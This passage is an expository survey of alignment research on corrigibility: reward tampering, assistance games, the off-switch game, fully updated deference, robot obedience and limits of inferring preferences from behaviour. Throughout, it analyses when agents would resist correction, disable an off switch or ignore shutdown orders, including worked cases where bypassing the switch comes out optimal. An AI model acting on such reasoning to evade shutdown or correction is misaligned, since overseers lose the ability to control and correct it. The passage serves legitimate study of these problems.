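### Learning the objective directly

Everitt and colleagues apply this method in their paper on reward tampering, which is also the source of the grid of rocks and diamonds. They call a design *direct learning* when the agent maximises the true objective and uses data from people to learn what that objective is. Their diagram of this design represents the evidential reading. Arrows run from the true objective to the rewards and the data. The agent's actions can affect the state of the world and the data, but no arrow leads from an action to the true objective.

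An agent of this kind cannot change its objective, so what matters is how it will treat the data. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions, which Harriet's order for coffee can illustrate:

1. *The data affects the world only through the agent.* If a barista also reads the order and makes the drink, Robbie may want to forge an order to get a coffee made.
2. *The true objective does not itself affect how the world changes.* If Harriet's tastes determine where she will spend the afternoon, Robbie may want her order as a clue to where she will be.
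3. *The reward does not depend on the data.* If what Harriet values is seeing "coffee" on the screen, Robbie can satisfy her by pressing the button.

Under these assumptions, the data can affect reward only through the agent's later actions. It is therefore useful only for choosing those actions, and it is informative only about the true objective. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only possible motive for influencing the data is to make it more informative about that objective.

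This is a more precise version of Russell's claim that hijacking a reward signal loses information. It extends the claim to many steps and any kind of signal, and identifies the conditions under which it holds. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, since people's preferences affect much of what happens around them. Everitt and colleagues accept that assumptions like these often won't hold fully, and recommend using them to judge individual cases.

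The counterfactual design gives a similar result under similar assumptions. The agent pursues the reward function it would have had under a safe default policy, so the only incentive it can have to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Even an agent that treats nothing as evidence can lack a motive to rewrite its reward function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that a program able to alter its own code should judge possible futures by the reward function it has now. If R₁ is its present function and R₂ the one it will have tomorrow, it scores tomorrow's state with R₁, so changing R₂ to give higher rewards would not raise that score.

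The agent's behaviour then depends on whether it plans for changes to its objective. Suppose it wants rocks today and expects a person to correct it tomorrow so that it wants diamonds. If it plans for the change, it will foresee that its later self will throw out the rocks, and it will try to prevent the correction. If it plans as though it will keep wanting rocks, it has no reason to prevent the correction or to bring it about. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a related aim, "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as if certain events could never happen.

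Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in the version of their grid where the agent can change what rocks and diamonds are worth. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can correct it by stepping on the user's square.

| Agent | Best plan in the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward agent | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collects both |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
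| Uses its current function and ignores changes | Passes the user, is corrected and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learner that trusts the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner that knows how the user makes corrections | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes does the right thing because the user is in its path, but unlike the direct learner, it would not make a detour to find the user. A direct learner can also prepare for several possible objectives at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the other two designs is between protecting the reward function from accidents, which favours the agent that plans for changes, and letting the user correct it, which favours the agent that ignores changes.

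A programmer trying to build a direct learner could easily make the mistake of having it form its best estimate of the objective from the data so far and using that estimate to score its plans. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces an agent that ignores changes. A true direct learner has to work out what it would learn while carrying out each plan, and judge the plan by the beliefs it would then hold. This is one reason the design takes so much computation.

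### Costs of putting the objective out of reach

An agent that cannot influence which objective it infers may still try to infer it faster by making its data more informative. This motive is usually welcome, but the agent may act on it in bad ways, for example through the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues mention.

If a direct learner's likelihood implies that a correction carries no information, the agent will also ignore it. This is harmless when the correction is mistaken, but a faulty likelihood can lead the agent to ignore a good correction, and the agent can't discover the fault from its own data.

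A counterfactual learner avoids this last difficulty because it can observe how people's corrections come about, though it has to assume that they would come about in the same way if it had followed the default policy. But it may ignore people for a different reason. Suppose Robbie's default is to stand still, but it actually breaks a vase, and Harriet tells it to be more careful with vases. If Robbie had stood still, the vase would have survived and Harriet would have had no reason to mention it, so Robbie may disregard the instruction.

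Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly" be riggable, because what people decide to change depends partly on what the agent does and tells them. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

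Learning can remain uninfluenceable under Russell's proposal, even though the proposal relies on people informing the machine as it operates. Harriet can correct Robbie by telling it something about what she wants, which Robbie treats as evidence about a fixed fact. She can also change the rule by which Robbie learns. She will need to do so if the rule is wrong, and this is the kind of correction that Robbie may have a reason to steer or resist.

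Everitt and colleagues suggest a combined design for this situation, in which the agent learns about a fixed objective but plans as though its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to prevent a change, so if the learning starts to go wrong, a person can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to make an agent accept updates to almost any goal. The agent is first allowed to refuse any update freely, so it has no need to block the update channel. Its reward for each action is the value it would expect from that action if it *refused* updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose that walking straight to a target while refusing updates is worth 9, and that disabling the update channel on the way is worth 8 because of the detour. Under the new reward, walking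 straight there while accepting updates is the best choice, because it is worth 9 plus the bonus. The agent considers only the reward for its next action, so it doesn't try to protect its goal for later.

In Hudson's experiments, this approach produced the intended behaviour in small grids, and a version written into the prompt had a similar effect on language models. The approach does not discourage an agent from blocking updates if doing so has no downside for the agent, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel has at least a slight downside. The agent also scores its actions as though no update will ever take effect, so it has no reason to seek one.

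## Deferring to people and accepting being switched off

Hudson's agent accepts updates because its designers give it extra reward for doing so. Russell expects that uncertainty about Harriet's preferences will lead a machine to accept correction without that reward. Whether it does depends on how Harriet responds to it, so a model of the situation has to treat her as a second decision-maker.

### Assistance games

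*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) supplied such a model, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot share one payoff, which depends on a hidden parameter θ that represents what the person values. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior probability distribution over it. At each step, both see the state s, then the person takes an action a₁ and the robot takes an action a₂. The payoff for that step is R(s, a₁, a₂; θ), and the best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total. The robot sees states and actions but never the payoff, so it has no reward signal to take control of.

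Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a person's reward function from their behavior and then acts on it. It assumes that people behave as they would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show why this is wasteful. Harriet makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot Robbie then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and that Robbie initially considers every split of value between the two equally likely. If Harriet ignored Robbie, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. Robbie would learn only that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but Robbie concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51 because her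 choice gives Robbie more useful information.

She can teach well only if she knows what Robbie already believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that both players can work out the robot's belief because they share the same prior in the model. A real owner would rarely know so much about a robot.

The robot also behaves differently when it can learn and act in the same period. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is the main advantage of assistance games over learning a reward function first. Suppose Harriet is asleep and Robbie doesn't know whether she will want coffee or tea. Robbie can boil the water, which either drink needs, and ask her when she wakes. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a robot in such a game will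 generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about a person's preferences, it will take actions that give the person more options. Most early examples had about ten possible objectives or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since extended the approach to far more.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of shutdown to a single decision. Robbie is considering an action worth U to Harriet. She knows U, but Robbie has only a probability distribution over it. Robbie can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for Harriet to allow it or switch Robbie off.

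If Harriet makes no mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and switches Robbie off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)],

where E is the average over Robbie's beliefs. Without waiting, Robbie can get only the better of its two other options, max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if Robbie thinks U could be positive or negative.

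Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because Harriet prevents the bad outcome.

This holds only if Harriet's decision is connected to U. If lightning switched Robbie off with probability 0.4 regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and Robbie would do better to disable the switch.

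Now suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which exceeds 2 only while e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, Robbie should wait if Harriet is less likely to be wrong than Robbie would be if it acted on its best guess. If Robbie were 90 percent sure that the action was good, it would wait only for a person who erred less than 10 percent of the time.

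A robot that is sure the action is good therefore has no motive to defer. It gains nothing by waiting for a perfect decision-maker to decide, and does worse by waiting for anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also consider a person who is Boltzmann-rational, and so errs less when more is at stake. If Robbie's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

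σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how quickly Harriet becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is any decision that overrides Robbie's best guess. The first term grows with Robbie's uncertainty and with how closely Harriet's decisions track U. The second term is what Robbie would lose if the corrections came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

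Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that Robbie becomes less useful if a designer makes it more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it always waits. The robot can no longer identify which action to propose, especially when it has many to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

A robot becomes less uncertain as it learns about Harriet, and once it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of "fully updated deference", and *updated deference* presents it as an obstacle to any scheme that relies on uncertainty to make a machine accept shutdown. A machine that can foresee losing its reason to defer may also have a reason to resist now, since being switched off would prevent it from acting on its better-informed beliefs later.

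The off-switch game leaves this possibility out because it ends with Harriet's decision, which is also Robbie's only source of information. Suppose Robbie could instead disable the switch, do nothing while it watched Harriet, and find out for certain whether its action was worth +10 or −10. If the action was worth −10, Robbie could do another job worth 3. This plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, which beats deferring even to a Harriet who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information might give a robot this incentive. Rohin Shah thinks a robot that disables its switch and then does nothing until it knows how to help is "not obviously bad". The danger is that the robot becomes confident in the wrong objective.

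*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates that danger with a machine that considers three objectives possible: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two objectives is right. Letting people take over looks better than guessing, provided they would achieve more than half of what the machine could achieve if it knew the answer. But it would do better still to keep control, find out which objective is right and pursue that. People want none of the three, so more evidence only helps the machine choose among bad objectives.

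Designers can't escape the problem by making the machine permanently uncertain about the objective. If nothing people do is evidence about the objective, the machine has no reason to defer to them. It will act on the average of its candidate objectives, as with Harriet's coffee and tea.

Shah replies that the argument is a problem only if the machine's beliefs are wrong. By the time it has nothing left to learn, a machine with a sound prior and likelihood should have worked out that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed. Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with this, since it accepts that designers who could write down a prior that led reliably to the right objective could let the machine improve itself at any speed. They disagree about how likely designers are to write such a prior. Shah considers it "quite a strong claim" that designers could not write even a reasonable one.

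In an exchange reported in the essay, Russell argued that writing down a procedure for learning preferences would be real progress, just as it would be for someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number to write down a procedure that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct procedure would probably be much simpler than a full description of what people want. But nobody has such a procedure, and a machine that learns by a flawed one will resist shutdown like any other machine with the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a machine's initial uncertainty gives people no lasting protection if its final beliefs are wrong, though it doesn't show that they will be.

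### When disobedience helps and when it harms

If a robot's model of a person is right, the person may be better off when the robot stops obeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), again including Russell, studied this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot assumes that each option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and uses the orders to learn the weights.

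The best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. If the person sometimes errs, it does better, but only by disobeying some orders. In the long run, it obeys an order only if that order is best for the person. An error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot than a careful person does, but their orders are noisier evidence, so the gain takes longer.

These results reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a café sells small, medium and large coffees, and Robbie considers only size. Robbie's model assumes that Harriet's liking for a coffee either rises or falls with its size, so her best choice is always the small or the large. When she orders the medium because it comes in a mug she likes, Robbie treats the order as a mistake and brings her something else. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots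 whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. The robot obeys the first ten orders, even those it disagrees with, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its first. A robot that picks whichever weights make an order most probable should nearly always pass this test, because it follows a first order whenever at least one set of weights makes that order the best. If it often fails, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and didn't make the others perform worse.

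Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this kind of check would miss. A robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, and the robot believes that it predicts the person perfectly. When it takes over, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every instruction to do so.

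In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips the sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. It takes the risky option and ignores any instruction to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the expected result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since the result can never exceed 2, the person would be better off without the robot, whatever instructions they gave.

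The robot is uncertain about its objective throughout, but not about the part that is wrong. Carey argues that an off switch is a last resort, so it should not depend on the robot having a correct prior and reward function. If the robot's code instead forces it to shut down on command, the person can order the safe option and then shutdown. That earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

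Forcing a robot to shut down on command fails if the robot can avoid receiving the command. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly better off, for instance because it could reuse the switch's parts. Carey recommends a small, verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system, and a slight incentive for the system to keep the module. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't supply a design.

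### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, Harriet knows everything Robbie knows. Garber, Russell and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

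| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code the assistant has. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and allow the code to run on version 2.0, where the average is 2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4. Even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's payoff, the best plan has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time.

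The assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three versions of the operating system. The assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but should wait for only one of the two kinds of code if the person sees the whole number. The person can then infer from the waiting which kind of code the assistant has, and knows enough about the version to use that information. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also reduce how often it defers.

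The assistant in the model has the right objective by assumption, so these departures from deference benefit the person. But they make the switch a weaker safeguard, because someone who sees an assistant act without asking can't tell whether it has helpful information or the wrong goal.

### Doubts about the value of asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this theorem may not apply to real machines. It covers agents that maximise expected value and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer might prefer a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a machine can have reason to avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute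 in general, so a machine that understood its own limits would not be certain of updating correctly. Neth points out that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations, but this does not establish how common those situations would be.

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. Deferring to Harriet's answer is different from learning it, because a robot that defers must obey a "no." Suppose a robot is considering a hotel booking whose value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Harriet always answers correctly, she approves 90 percent of the time and an approved booking is worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer the robot receives is wrong with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the robot should book without asking once e exceeds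 about 1.2 percent. The wrong answer might come from a noisy microphone, or from Harriet lying or deceiving herself. At an error rate of 2 percent, the robot would be willing to listen to the answer but would book the hotel whatever it heard.

One reply is that a robot shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes, and Milli and colleagues' results support this. Neth accepts this reply for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying a good prior over those preferences may be just as hard. Deferring almost every time is also not enough, because one failure could be irreversible. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a robot considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would accept this, and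 doubts that it would understand their answer, it will go ahead without asking.

### Shutdown without learned preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley separates accepting shutdown from learning what people want. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents discriminating and patient enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their off switch, even when they must give something up to do so. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training a machine to have preferences only between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time, and to choose at random between futures of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such a machine acts as though it were certain that it can't affect when it will be shut down, and argues that it therefore won't give anything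 up to delay or hasten shutdown. This would hold even for a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, so the designers don't need to get human preferences right first. The proposed training method gives the machine less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length, and it has worked in simple reinforcement learning agents. The condition doesn't restrict the machine's goals while it is running, so designers would still need another way to give it good ones.

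## What behaviour cannot reveal about preferences

Even if Robbie knew exactly what Harriet would do in every situation, many different preferences would still fit her behaviour, and some of them would require very different help.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the basic version, the person behaves optimally and the learner knows how the environment works. A reward function then fits if, in every state, the person's action is worth at least as much in the long run as any alternative.

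A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because every action is then worth 0. Many other reward functions usually pass too. Ng and Russell suggested picking one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This lets the learner choose a reward function, but doesn't show that the choice is correct.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in scale and zero point. A reward of zero for every state is harder to dismiss. Someone who cares about nothing might behave in any way, including exactly as Harriet does, so no number of observations can rule out that reward. Amin and Singh assume that the person cares about something.

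Watching the person in other environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. If Harriet always takes coffee when a café offers coffee, tea and water, Robbie doesn't know whether she prefers tea to water, but it can find out on a day when the coffee has run out. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward function, except for its units. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch find in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that combining environments also reduces the ambiguity when people choose with some randomness.

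### Reward shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Let γ be the *discount factor*, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step counts as 9 now. Let Φ be a *potential*, which assigns any number at all to each state, except that a state where everything ends gets 0. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

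R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Harriet can walk straight to her office or stop at a café on the way. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 at home, 10 at the café and 0 at the office, where the walk ends. Walking straight to the office adds 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 to her reward. If she stops at the café, arriving adds 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 and leaving adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Leaving happens one step later, so the total is 7 + 0.9 × (−10) = −2, the same as for the direct walk.

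The totals match because each potential after home enters the sum twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and discounting makes the two cancel exactly. This leaves only −Φ(home), which changes every route from home by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Designers use this technique, called *reward shaping*, to give an agent hints during training without changing what it should finally do. The same property is a problem for Robbie, who can't tell from Harriet's choice of route whether she is indifferent to the café or delighted to arrive and miserable to leave.

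Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour however the environment works.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) shows what a learner could never discover from several kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. The paper calls a reward function *partially identifiable* if the evidence narrows it down to a group of candidates but no further.

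One of these ambiguities arises when an action has several possible results. The person's choice depends only on the average reward over those results, so the learner can't tell how the reward is divided among them. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, the reward could be 1 in each, or 5 in one and −3 in the other.

| Evidence in unlimited quantity | What the learner still can't determine |
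|---|---|
| Behaviour that is always optimal | Almost everything except which actions are best |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Comparisons of complete sequences of events, with Boltzmann errors | Some kinds of shaping, and the reward for steps that nobody could reach |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with Boltzmann errors | The reward for impossible steps |
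| Comparisons of fragments, without errors | At least the units, and sometimes everything except which steps are better and which are worth 0 |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her preferences than one who doesn't. If Harriet chooses coffee over tea 73.1 percent of the time and β is 1, Robbie can work out that coffee is worth exactly 1 more to her than tea. If she makes no mistakes and always chooses coffee, the difference could be 0.01 or 100. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the errors following the Boltzmann formula.

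Ambiguity about a person's preferences matters only if the remaining possibilities would lead the AI to act differently. Suppose Robbie, a robot, knows only that Harriet ranks coffee above tea and tea above water. It can bring her tea, or use a faulty machine that gives coffee half the time and water otherwise. If coffee is worth 1 to her and water 0, using the machine is worth 0.5 on average. Robbie should bring tea if tea is worth 0.9 and use the machine if tea is worth 0.1, but Harriet's ranking is the same in both cases. Most of the other kinds of evidence are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment where the learning took place.

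An agent may also fail to find the best behaviour, and then the objective's ranking of the other behaviours matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal behaviour doesn't determine this ranking in all but the simplest environments.

### Using the objective somewhere new

The ambiguities become much more serious if a machine learns an objective in one environment and pursues it in another. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

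Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right. Another gives −1 for a step directly right and 2 for either diagonal step to the right. On the slippery grid, trying to step right has an expected reward of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. If steps to the left have the opposite rewards and steps straight up or down have none, every action has the same expected reward under both functions, so no amount of behaviour on this grid can distinguish them. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right is best under the first function and going left is best under the second.

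Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen even if the two environments differ only slightly and in a single state. Some candidates that fit the behaviour are then as far apart as their measure of distance allows. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, and Harriet's walk shows why. The potential of 10 at the café made no difference when γ was 0.9. If Robbie plans with γ = 0.95, stopping at the café adds 7 + 0.95 × (−10) = −2.5, while going straight to the office still adds −2. Robbie would now see a reason to avoid the café, and a potential of 1,000 would make the gap a hundred times larger.

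These are worst cases. The grid example also needs rewards that depend on where a step happens to end. A learner that prefers simple reward functions would favour the one that gives 1 for every step to the right. Skalse and Abate note that this preference helps if the true reward function is also likely to be simple.

Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer people's preferences from a series of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) presents a standard remedy, assuming that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in each state. If Robbie knew that leaving the café had a reward of zero for Harriet, it could rule out the potential of 10.

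Inverse reinforcement learning can still be very useful. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But ambiguity about preferences does the least harm in tasks like this one, where the system recommends routes on the same roads where people revealed their preferences.

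### Preferences and ways of choosing

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into choices. Kang describes two ways to explain why Harriet, who usually orders coffee, sometimes orders tea. Economists typically suppose that a passing taste, which the observer can't see, made tea the better choice that day. In the machine learning version, Harriet values some randomness in her own behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, the two models predict exactly the same choices, even though Harriet has a particular wish for tea only in the first.

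The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described an idealised version of the problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano argues that even this is hard, because the learner needs to know which of the person's actions are mistakes. A model that predicts behaviour perfectly will predict the mistakes without labelling them. A machine could imitate Harriet without knowing which of her actions are mistakes, but it would need to know this to get her what she wants more reliably than she can herself.

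Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π is what the person would do in every situation, a pair fits when

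p(R) = π.

Any reward function can be paired with some planner so that the two together fit the observed behaviour π. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose Harriet vows on Monday to go on a diet and eats a slice of cake on Tuesday.

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
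|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To lose weight | Sensibly, except when cake is near | Keeping cake out of sight |
| Fully rational | To vow on Monday and eat cake on Tuesday | She always takes the best option | Serving the cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To make no vow and eat no cake | She always takes the worst option | Preventing both |
| No preferences | Nothing | She follows a fixed rule: vow, then eat | Nothing |

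The last three readings fit any behaviour. The rational reading assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Harriet does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational reading assigns −1 to whatever she does, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The third sets every reward to 0 and uses the planner that ignores rewards.

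Watching Harriet in new environments doesn't help, because each of these pairs predicts everything she would do anywhere, including what she would say. If she tells Robbie on Wednesday that she regrets the cake, then on the rational reading she also wanted to say so.

A behavioural scientist might explain the cake by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward becomes much more tempting when it is very close. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out which preferences a learner could recover from people who choose this way. But to use the result, the learner must first assume that Harriet chooses this way.

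### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be turned into π by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a few lines of code, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

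Each of the three strange readings can be built from π in a few more lines, so

K(strange reading) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these show that no pair that fits can be much simpler than the strange readings. The ordinary reading is probably considerably more complex, because it has to include how strongly cake tempts Harriet and many similar facts. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and change their minds about it.

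Choosing the simplest explanation of Harriet's behaviour can't even establish whether she wants to lose weight or gain it. The ordinary reading is that she wants to lose weight but gives in when cake is near. Reversing it takes only two minus signs, one on her preferences and one on how she acts on them. In the reversed reading, she wants to gain weight but acts against that goal except when cake is near.

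Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary reading is more complex, and they support this with arguments like these. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the right answer had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the answer. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's forum post about the theorem, notes that the proof is specific to this measure of complexity and only suggests that the methods used in practice to favour simple models would also fail.

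A person's thought process could provide evidence about their preferences that their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want to win money, having worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her thought process would show her motive, as long as the observer could tell which parts of it were about the cards and which were about Bob.

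Even a complete description of how an agent works may not settle what it prefers. In Armstrong's post, an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. One could say that the switch forces the agent to act against its wishes, that it frees the agent to do what it wanted all along, or that it changes what the agent enjoys. The program is only a few lines long, and nothing in it favours one description over the others.

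### Supplying the missing assumptions

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a machine needs them too, because it can't get them from observation alone.

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions about what people prefer might be enough. The commenter had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than for self-stabbing. Assuming that the sandwich was the better option rules out the reading in which people act against their preferences and the one in which they have none. Armstrong agreed, but replied that vast numbers of wrong reward functions would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by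 hand. The commenter still expected a reasonable set of examples to leave mostly acceptable candidates. Neither had a worked-out method for settling the question.

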